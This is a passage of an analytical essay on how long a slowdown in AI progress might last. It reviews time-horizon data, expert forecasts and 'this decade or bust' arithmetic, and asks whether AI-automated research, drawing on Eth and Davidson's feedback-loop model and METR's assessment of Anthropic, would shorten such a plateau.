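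Reliability has lagged behind, as Marcus says. By September 2026 the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was only about three hours. But METR finds that this horizon follows a very similar trend to the 50 percent horizon, so its shorter length isn't a sign that progress is levelling off. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, so nobody can check Marcus's doubts about the highest levels of reliability.

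Marcus can be considered right about scaling only if reasoning training counts as a new approach rather than as scaling. It uses enormous amounts of compute, but it is also a new method and often relies on software that checks answers. The label makes little difference to a forecast of a plateau's length, because even if pure scaling did run into limits after GPT-4, the resulting gap in overall progress lasted at most about 18 months.

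In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus points out that several company leaders now seem to share his view. Altman said he would bet that researchers can still find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman could expect a better architecture without thinking that transformers have stopped improving, and OpenAI has kept expanding its data centres.

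A different objection is that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in actual research than on METR's tests. The length of task that AI could complete within OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the objection doesn't imply that AI has stopped improving. If Naam is right, though, practical usefulness could plateau while benchmark scores were still rising, and forecasters who watched only benchmarks would miss it.

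The most recent warning comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes a panel of experts every five years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel of 12 concluded on 10 November that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new, high-quality data, while compute for frontier models had become too expensive. The panel expects progress to continue, with the next phase coming from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

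METR's findings about Anthropic, published five days earlier, are consistent with the panel's view of algorithms, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Mythos and the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggest that larger training runs also still improve models. Longer reasoning also needs a lot of compute, so it wouldn't free companies from the costs that worry the panel. The panel's report is less than a month old, so it is too early to say whether progress will shift as the panel expects. The panel itself wrote that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

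## Forecasts of how long a plateau would last

Estimates of how long a plateau would last run from a few months to several decades, mostly because forecasters have answered different questions. A few have estimated how long AI might go without a particular ability, or how long a shock might hold back large training runs. Most have given only a date for AGI. That date sets an upper limit on the plateau's length, since AGI could presumably restart progress by doing AI research itself. The plateau might end years earlier if a new technique restored the old pace.

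### Reasons to expect a short stall or none

In January 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, called a stall "a minority scenario", less likely than continued progress (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). In the same interview, also quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), he saw a "clear possibility" that researchers would meet an unforeseen difficulty and not solve it quickly. He gave no number for the chance of a stall or for its length. His main concern was a financial crash, because the people investing trillions of dollars expect AI to keep improving at about the current pace.

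A crash could lengthen a plateau by cutting off money for research. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, quoted by Landymore, wrote that only AGI would justify the investments planned for the coming decade. If Cahn is right, investors might withdraw even after a short stall. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought AI could be a huge business even without AGI, by changing advertising, search and software.

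The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reports a similar disagreement about how much AI could earn if it stopped improving. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, expected companies to automate white-collar jobs within five years even without further progress, by collecting data on each kind of work. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because the models couldn't learn from experience as an employee does. If Bricken is right, AI companies would earn enough during a plateau to keep funding research to end it. Both were discussing the models of mid-2025, and the much higher revenue of 2026 makes it more plausible that research would continue through a plateau of a year or two.

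80,000 Hours makes the main argument for a short plateau, which is that researchers start looking for a new driver when they notice the old one weakening. The survey forecasts at least one more driver by 2030. If new drivers arrive at random, on average every one or two years, the chance of at least one between October 2026 and the end of 2029 is 80 to 96 percent.

Part of that search is already under way. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left frontier companies to build alternatives to large language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn from images and other observations to predict the results of an action. Other start-ups want systems to learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. Transformer finds little hard evidence that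 scaling will stop working soon. If it did stop, some of the work on a replacement would already be done.

80,000 Hours expects researchers to keep finding new drivers as long as compute and research talent keep rising. That condition could hold during a plateau in returns, but not during a plateau in compute, so the case for a short plateau is much stronger if chips remain plentiful. A driver that arrives in 2027 might also have used up its easy early growth by 2029, as reinforcement learning did within about two years.

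Patel drew a less hopeful lesson from the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o1. He argued that if a seemingly simple idea took that long to implement, harder problems, such as using a computer as well as an office worker, should take longer. But he expected some warning before a breakthrough, because companies have a strong incentive to release new abilities early. Users would probably see a flawed version of a model that learns on the job before one that worked well.

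80,000 Hours also considers plateaus caused by outside events. An economic crisis, a war over Taiwan or a severe regulatory crackdown could delay larger training runs by several years. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 percent probability of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's chip factories. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI could still progress for a while on chips already installed, and that new factories in the United States could resume supply within a couple of years.

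That is one of the few direct estimates of how long a plateau in compute would last. It looks optimistic if it means a return to the old rate of growth, because the first replacement factories would restore only part of the lost production.

### Waiting for a missing ability

Some researchers expect AI to keep improving but to lack something important until a new approach supplies it. Ilya Sutskever took this position in a November 2025 interview with Patel. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, followed by a second age of research beginning in 2026. All the dates could be off by a few years.

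Sutskever predicted that AI systems would learn as people do, and become superhuman as a result, in "five to twenty" years (between 2030 and 2045). Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified that existing methods would continue to bring improvements and that progress wouldn't stall (The Decoder, 2025), so his range isn't a forecast of how long a plateau would last. The earlier age of research wasn't a plateau either, since it began with AlexNet and included the transformer. If the second age resembles it, progress would depend more on ideas and less on spending, but wouldn't necessarily be slow.

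The range has little support. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* criticizes Sutskever for offering no evidence for it and not explaining what engineering principles would lead there. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and would benefit if research mattered more than the size of a training run. Still, the range is compatible with the historical rate of one fundamental advance every ten years. At that rate, there is a 47 percent chance the next advance takes between 5 and 20 years, a 39 percent chance it comes sooner and a 14 percent chance it takes longer.

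In June 2025, Patel gave a more precise estimate for much the same ability, an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands an employer's preferences and audience. Patel saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to existing models, but seven years seemed to him long enough to find one, because OpenAI had released the first GPT only seven years earlier. That is a guess by analogy, though it happens to match the median wait of 6.9 years for a fundamental advance.

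Some people who reject large language models as a route to AGI still think it could come fairly soon. LeCun, for example, has said that scaling them won't produce human-level AI, but according to 80,000 Hours, he said in 2025 that AGI might be several years away rather than decades.

The forum writer Thane Ruthenis published a more pessimistic forecast, the "bear case", in 2025. He thought language models had reached most of their potential for general reasoning with GPT-3.5, and that later improvements only made the same ability more visible. He expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable tools for fixed tasks, but not much better at work whose results are hard to check. AGI would need a breakthrough, which he thought would probably come in the 2030s. He based that date on a rough judgment of how many ideas were missing and how large they were, and he didn't expect the wait to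 last 50 years. He thought the resulting AI would by default kill everyone within a year of the breakthrough.

In the formula for a plateau's length, Ruthenis's forecast amounts to roughly 5 to 15 years of searching for a breakthrough and less than a year for it to produce results. Several readers gave the overall picture a 60 to 80 percent chance of being right. One doubted that a single breakthrough would be enough, and another thought it plausible that the wait would last decades.

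Events in 2026 have gone against much of this forecast. One reader had grouped it with a post about how badly Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon. Claude Fable 5 has since completed *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only the images on the screen, about as well as a person, according to 80,000 Hours. AI has also solved mathematical problems that nobody could have expected GPT-3.5 to solve, even with better packaging. Ruthenis's claim about long, poorly defined projects has more support. 80,000 Hours still finds AI weaker at them and considers this the best argument against rapid progress by 2030.

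Forecasts of this kind can become outdated quickly, because they depend on knowing which abilities are missing. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents really work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Lengths implied by dates for AGI

In September 2025, Nesov, whose compute calculations suggest a sharp slowdown after 2028, made one of the more detailed forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Nesov assigned a 30 percent chance to AGI by about 2030, 50 percent to between 2030 and 2045, and 20 percent to later, with a median of about 2034. The last 20 percent includes the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development, which Nesov thinks would probably last a long time if governments established it credibly.

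Nesov's figures imply that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, there is a 71 percent chance that it arrives by 2045 and a 29 percent chance that it takes longer. A wait that long would not necessarily be a plateau, because AI could improve a great deal and still fall short of AGI. Nesov forecasts that compute will still grow a thousandfold between 2030 and 2045, and that developers will have time for practical engineering they skipped during the boom.

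A lower estimate comes from a LessWrong discussion about what would happen if the current wave of progress fizzled out. One participant saw no strong reason to expect a much better approach in the following five or ten years. The participant argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't discovered how the brain produces intelligence. Even if language models showed some intelligence before they stopped improving, the participant added, that wouldn't prove researchers were one simple insight away. The participant suspected that many people still expected AGI within a decade without having asked whether that would be reasonable if language models failed.

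Another participant put the chance of AGI in the decade after such a fizzle at around 20 percent, depending on the kind of fizzle. The participant estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later, so researchers could, for the first time, afford many experiments at that scale. The participant thought this and increased investment in AI research justified no more than about 25 percent over ten years. What researchers had learned from language models would add something even if the models themselves weren't enough.

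A 20 percent chance over a decade implies a median wait of 31 years if the chance stays the same every year. This is the most direct support in these forecasts for a stall that lasts decades. The estimate is again for AGI, though, and a technique that only restored the old pace should be easier to find. It also assumes that language models fail, which the participant didn't consider certain.

80,000 Hours divides the future into scenarios:

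| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | AI has transformative effects within the next few years |
| Medium | 30% | Progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI still becomes transformative before 2036 |
| Others, including long | 30% | In the long scenario, AI automates well-defined tasks but can't do the open-ended work needed for faster growth, and the world looks fairly normal for decades |

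These probabilities exclude a major deliberate pause, and the survey's author warns that they can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. The medium scenario comes closest to a forecast of a plateau's length. In that scenario, companies would probably still develop an automated coder in the early 2030s. AI better than human experts could follow about a year later, or it could take 3 to 10 years. If it took about a year, the slowdown would last only a few years.

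The last 30 percent is an upper limit on the chance of a plateau lasting decades, because it also covers other outcomes. If AI doesn't become transformative before the slowdown, that limit rises to 50 percent (30 out of the remaining 60). Someone who reads only the headline figure could therefore underestimate the survey's probability of a long plateau once a slowdown has begun.

### Whether it is "this decade or bust"

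Many forecasts with a long tail rely on a claim that Patel summed up in 2025 as "this decade or bust". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in 2024. Patel argued that training compute couldn't keep growing fourfold a year past 2030, so further progress would have to come mainly from algorithms. By then, researchers would already have found the easy algorithmic improvements, at least within deep learning. He concluded that the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply, leaving a relatively normal world until the 2030s or even the 2040s. He admitted that "bust" was too strong a word for a lower yearly probability.

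80,000 Hours also argues that if AI that can contribute to AI research doesn't arrive before 2028–2032, its yearly chance of arriving falls substantially. The survey contrasts this with the common assumption that AGI is about as likely to arrive in one five-year period as in the next.

The claim is easiest to examine as an equation. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough, provided that AGI hasn't already arrived. With *E* for effective compute and *q* for the chance attached to each tenfold increase, the rate at which AGI arrives is

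$$h(t) = q\,\frac{d}{dt}\log_{10}E(t)$$

The rate depends only on how fast effective compute is growing. Suppose also that the yearly chance of AGI is 10 percent while effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The next table shows what happens after compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold:

| Growth of effective compute | Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait in years | Chance within ten years |
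|---|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold, with no slowdown | 10% | 6.6 | 65% |
| 4.5-fold, if algorithms improve as before | 6.2% | 10.9 | 47% |
| 2.1-fold, if algorithms slow in proportion | 3.0% | 22 | 27% |

If the arrival rate were constant, the figures in the top row would apply whatever happened to compute. The slowdown therefore more than triples the median wait under one set of assumptions but doesn't change it under another.

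A graph of when someone expects AGI can't show which assumption the person holds. At a constant 10 percent a year, the first year receives 10 percentage points of probability and the tenth only about 4, because AGI has probably arrived by then. The graph slopes downwards even though the chance never changes. To test for a "bust", one has to calculate the chance among the cases in which AGI is still missing. If the probability that AGI hasn't arrived falls from *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>2</sub> over *n* years, the average yearly chance is

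$$1 - \left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

For Nesov's forecast, this gives a yearly chance of 1 − (0.2/0.7)<sup>1/15</sup>, or 8.0 percent, between 2030 and 2045. The yearly chance also averages 8.0 percent between September 2025 and the start of 2030, rising from about 4.5 percent before 2028 to about 12 percent in 2028 and 2029. So although Nesov expects compute growth to become very slow, the yearly chance after 2030 is only about a third below its peak.

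This follows from how Nesov divided the probability of AGI among tenfold increases in compute. Up to 2030, the next tenfold increase gets 10 percentage points and the one after it gets 20. From 2030 to 2045, three more get about 17 points each. But only 70 points are left by 2030, so if AGI hasn't already arrived, each of these three has a better chance of leading to it than either of the earlier two did. Nesov attributes part of this better chance to the extra time for engineering. In effect, the extra time makes up for much of the loss from slower compute growth.

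Measured by these averages, the other forecasts do imply a fall:

| Forecast | Yearly chance before the slowdown | Yearly chance after it | Median wait after it, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, 2025 | 8% | 8% | 8 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | 15–20% | 9–11% | 6–7 |
| Patel, 2025 | 9% | 3% | 25 |
| LessWrong participant, if progress fizzles | – | 2% | 31 |

The range for 80,000 Hours depends on whether the fast scenario ends at the start or the end of 2029. Its median waits would be longer if the yearly chance kept falling after 2035, as the survey's argument suggests. Patel's row is rougher still because it combines forecasts of two slightly different things: the even chance of human-like learning by 2032 and the 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 that Patel gave to the Limitless Podcast. Together, they still fit the claim that the yearly chance would fall sharply.

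Whether the fall is realistic depends on whether discoveries track how fast research inputs are growing or how large they are. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, it would still be 11 times as large in 2035 as in 2029, so researchers could run far more experiments each year than they can now. If each experiment had the same chance of producing the missing idea, the yearly chance of AGI would rise during a compute plateau. If AGI instead needs a training run of a certain size, slower compute growth delays it directly. The yearly chance would also be lower if ideas keep getting harder to find.

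The participant who started from the compute of a human lifetime thinks enough compute for AGI may already exist. If so, the limits of 2030 matter little, though they matter a great deal on the threshold view. Nobody knows which view is right, so the yearly chance could plausibly fall sharply, but slower compute growth alone doesn't imply that it will. The argument is a stronger reason to expect slower progress, because the evidence on time horizons links the pace of progress more directly to compute.

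### How forecasts changed in late 2026

Patel abandoned the longer forecast in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went in two years from struggling with school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect known ideas.

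The ability that Patel called missing in 2025 is still missing. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, acknowledges that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. He now expects AI systems that do research, rather than people, to find the solution. He thinks this makes a breakthrough before the limits of 2030 more likely, but it doesn't refute what he wrote about the years after 2030 if no breakthrough comes.

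Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, expected AGI in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). In an older forecast, reported in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected American economic growth to exceed 5 percent a year in about 2055 to 2060, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected this by 2035 to 2040. Erdil's forecasts have clearly moved earlier, but the size of the shift is uncertain because they concern different milestones.

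Erdil's 2040 forecast doesn't imply a plateau, because a forecaster who expects steady improvement can still choose a late date if much remains to be done. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be rapid progress. His earlier caution came from the difficulty of common sense, physical work and acting independently over long periods.

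Erdil's figures don't settle whether the yearly chance falls, either. In the debate he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Patel's introduction gives about 20 percent before 2029. If such an explosion also meant full automation, Patel's figure would imply a yearly chance of about 10 percent until 2029 and 4 percent from then until 2040. The low end of Erdil's range, 10 percent over three years, would instead imply a yearly chance that rises from 3.5 to about 5 percent. Whether Erdil appears to believe in "this decade or bust" therefore depends on small differences in the near-term figure.

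Daniel Kokotajlo, the other participant, puts the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. If they are right, a compute slowdown in 2029 would come too late to hold AI back. But their forecasts are mainly reasons to doubt that a plateau will begin, and are much less useful for estimating how long one would last.

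### A worked example

The formula *D* = *s* + *p* − *l* can combine the separate estimates into a plateau length. The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In both, compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year at the start of 2029.

| | Optimistic inputs | Pessimistic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pace during the slowdown | Two years' progress takes 3.3 | Two years' progress takes 6.8 |
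| What has to arrive | A new driver, at one every 18 months | A fundamental advance, at one every ten years |
| When the search begins | Two years before the slowdown | At the start of the slowdown |
| Median time to discovery, *s* | −1 year | 6.9 years |
| Time to pay off, *p* | 1 year | 3 years |
| Lag before the slowdown shows, *l* | 2 years | 1 year |
| Visible plateau, *D* | None | 8.9 years |

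With the optimistic inputs, researchers find the technique around the start of 2028 and it takes effect a year later, two years before the slowdown would have become visible in 2031. With the pessimistic inputs, progress visibly slows in 2030 and recovers near the end of 2038. Progress over those 8.9 years equals about 2.6 years at the old pace, a loss of 6.3 years.

The two values of *D* differ by 10.9 years. The size of the missing advance accounts for 5.9 of those years, the head start for 2, the pay-off time for 2 and the lag for 1. Better data on how quickly companies turn chips into models would therefore narrow the forecast less than knowing whether another new driver would be enough.

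Luck in the search also matters. Even with the optimistic inputs, the chance of a visible plateau is 14 percent, because the search may take more than three years. With the pessimistic inputs, the plateau has a 10 percent chance of lasting less than three years, a 27 percent chance of lasting more than 15, and a 10 percent chance of lasting more than 25.

A forecaster who considered both sets of inputs equally likely would get:

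- a 43 percent chance of no visible plateau;
- a 37 percent chance of one longer than five years;
- a 14 percent chance of one longer than 15 years.

The median would be 2.3 years, although neither set of inputs makes a plateau of about that length likely.

The pessimistic column could underestimate how long a plateau would last. If the rate of fundamental advances fell by 10 percent a year as funding or new ideas ran out, the median plateau would last 14.4 years, with a 39 percent chance that the advance never came. Several pessimistic inputs could also easily occur together, because a severe chip shortage would slow progress, reduce the number of experiments and leave less spare hardware for a new technique. However, both columns take their arrival rates from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems that took over part of the search could shorten the plateau in either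 column.

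## Whether AI research done by AI would shorten a plateau

Forecasters base their estimates of how often new techniques arrive on decades in which people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems could look for the next technique themselves, a plateau might be much shorter or never begin. AI already does a large share of the work at leading companies, but most of the evidence is about AI carrying out known methods, and ending a plateau in returns would take a new method.

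### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how AI research could feed on itself even if the amount of hardware never grew:

1. AI systems propose changes to models and training methods, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.
2. Some of the changes make models more capable, or let them do the same work with less computation.
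3. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. This larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

Many copies of an AI researcher could run from the start, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until efficiency gains reduced the compute needed.

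Each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. In Eth and Davidson's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling rises:

| AI researchers running | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months taken | Papers needed, if it rises by half each time | Months taken |
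|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number triples, each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. If it rises by half, each doubling takes 25 percent less time than the last, and progress mathematically becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far beyond human ability those limits are.

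Eth and Davidson put the condition into one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

$$2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get faster and the loop sustains itself with no new hardware. If *r* is below 1, they get slower. In the example, *r* is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

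A feedback loop that slows over time can still produce large gains. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to a year of combined hardware and software progress in 2025.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant, but in the slowdown that several forecasters expect around 2029, compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year. The loop could then restore the old pace without reaching *r* = 1. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in line with effective compute. If compute grows at the exponential rate *g* and *r* is below 1, effective compute eventually grows at the rate

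$$\frac{g}{1-r}$$

Without the feedback, when research effort grows only as fast as compute, the rate is (1 + *r*)*g*. For compute growth of 1.5-fold a year, this gives:

| *r* | Yearly growth of effective compute without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 0.84 | 2.1-fold | 12.6-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.2-fold | 58-fold |

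Effective compute grew about twelvefold a year before the slowdown, so an *r* of 0.84 would be enough to end the plateau. With an *r* of 0.5, having AI do the research would make little difference. The calculation is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that *r* stays constant and that AI has fully taken over the research. But it shows why forecasters who disagree only slightly about *r* can expect plateaus of very different lengths.

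Past estimates of *r* vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson guess that *r* for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. But all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year.

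### Experiments, training time and data

With the same chips, a million AI researchers can't run more experiments than a thousand people can, even though they can think of more. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their research equation that past progress came mainly from running more and larger experiments. If so, progress would fade during a compute plateau however many researchers there were.

Eth and Davidson give several replies:

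- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- AI researchers could waste less compute by finding bugs in advance, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping each one as soon as the result was clear.
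- They could concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as prompting and the software around a model, or eventually find methods that don't rely on expensive training.

The reply about small experiments is least convincing for large advances. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and a small experiment would have shown only part of it. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that researchers used to find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped changing. They therefore lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2. A compute plateau would last almost as long as it would without AI researchers if *r* were 0.5, and there would be no plateau if *r* were 2.

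Training time could also slow the loop, since a new generation of AI systems can't start doing research until developers have trained it. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, a company could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one trip round the loop falls rapidly to zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential without this. This is a strong objection to the most extreme forecasts, but ending a plateau requires much less growth than they predict. A loop that took six months per trip could still shorten a plateau that would otherwise last seven years.

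Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, but will probably need a new paradigm to learn from much less data in other fields. AI researchers might then have to make a fundamental advance before automated AI research could improve AI at most other work.

### The AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation by the AI Futures Project that includes both the loop and a slowdown. The simulation extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding. Slower growth in compute and staff delays that point, while AI's own contribution to research brings it forward. The forecasters also think each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, since an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length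 would have an infinite horizon. They run the model many times with different inputs, some based on data and the rest on intuition.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an automated coder that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, which also needs research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without people. By then, faster coding helps less and less because the company is short of compute for experiments. The pace depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is similar to Eth and Davidson's condition, but with better taste in place of more copies.

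In some runs, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months. In others, the self-improvement loop stops, and AI improves no further until companies have more compute. A compute plateau could therefore continue even after AI had taken over all AI research. This result comes from forecasters who expect unusually fast progress.

The forecast dates have changed a great deal. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2085. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year, and 60 percent within three. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance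 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

If the new dates are right, AI will have taken over the research before compute growth slows in 2029. But within a year, the expected date for the harder milestone moved to more than four years before the old date for the easier one. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one in 2026 at only about 4 percent. Since the forecasts moved this far on one year's evidence, they could also move back.

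### Evidence that AI speeds up research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's work, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

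That assumes the remaining three-quarters of the work is no harder to automate than the first quarter. An AI can also lead a project without inventing anything, for example by running experiments that someone else thought of. The 26 percent figure doesn't separate such projects from those where the AI invented something, so it is evidence that AI can manage research but not that it can find new training methods.

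The evidence on coding is about carrying out ideas. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates the resulting productivity gain for a researcher who used to spend half of each day coding. A standard economic formula gives a gain of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8-fold. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the gain is 2.3- to 2.7-fold. Kwa warns that AI may write more than twice as much code as people do for the same function, and that some of it may be barely useful. If only half of the code written with AI counted, useful output would have risen fourfold, and the standard formula would give a twofold gain.

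The most detailed investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied the company's compute, staffing, surveys and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation.

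Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

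Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs it would soon do more on its own. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. AI may therefore have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by helping people try out their own ideas faster, without inventing a new driver of progress.

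### Evidence that AI finds new methods

In August, METR looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries since about January 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* finds the sharpest increase in computer security. For example, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics sped up somewhat, though METR found this harder to measure. Seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear acceleration.

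Two of the seven are close to the kind of invention that could end a plateau. The goal of the nanoGPT contest is to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the goal of the CIFAR-10 contest is to do the same with a program that recognises images. By August, AI had contributed five improvements to nanoGPT, a fairly small share of the total progress. It also held the latest accepted CIFAR-10 record, which cut the previous time by about 23 percent, but people had made gains of that size before. So AI had invented some better training methods, but not enough to change the pace of progress in either contest.

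AI companies may be making faster progress in secret. Anthropic also restricts how much its public models help with developing frontier AI, which could hold back outsiders. METR suggests that security may have advanced faster because people spent far more on using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

Redwood Research's spring 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) shows more directly the difference between carrying out work and finding ideas. It reports that AI agents given two very large software projects did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. The agents could write tests, see what failed and keep fixing it, so their mistakes rarely did lasting harm. On an AI research task that involved improving something people had already optimised well, similar agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress. They were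 poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

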